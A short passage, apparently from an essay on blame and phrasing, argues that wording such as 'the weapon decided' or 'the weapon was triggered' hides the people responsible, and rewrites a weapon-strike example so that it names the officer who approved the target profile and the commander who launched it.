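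However, an investigator who replaced "the weapon decided" with "the weapon was triggered" might make things worse. The new phrase leaves out the commander, just as "the candle toppled" left out what Mrs Smith did, which reduced the blame on her. It would be better to write that an officer approved the target profile in March without checking it against the enemy's ambulances, that the commander launched the weapon over the road, and that it struck a vehicle that matched the profile.
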